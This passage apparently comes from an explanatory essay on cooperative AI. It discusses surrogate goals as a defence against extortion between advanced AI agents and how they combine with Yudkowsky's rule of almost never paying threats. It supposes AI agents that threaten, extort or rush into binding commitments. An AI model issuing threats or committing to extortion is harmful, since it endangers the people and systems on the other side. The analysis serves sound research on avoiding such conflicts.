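An agent also risks waiting too long to adopt a surrogate goal. If surrogate goals work only when adopted before an agent's other commitments, the agent has another reason to hurry. Rushing to adopt one is probably less dangerous than rushing to make a demand, because the agent can still decide later what to ask for. However, a badly chosen surrogate goal could attract threats or fail to deflect them.

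### Would capable agents need any of this?

Samin expects smart agents to avoid these conflicts by following policies that make threats unprofitable. The agenda is also partly optimistic. It describes advanced AIs as likely to use safe improvements by default, but not overwhelmingly likely, because the AIs or their developers might first make commitments that rule those improvements out.

Surrogate goals can also be combined with Yudkowsky's rule. Under that rule, the victim in the extortion example almost never pays, and loses about 92 on average if the extortionist always carries out its threat. If the extortionist threatened to make the sphere instead, at the same loss to itself, the victim could pay just as rarely and lose less than 1 on average. The extortionist would still gain nothing by making the threat. The combination would protect the victim from opponents that misjudged its policy,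 but not from one that had committed to the original threat before the victim adopted the surrogate goal.
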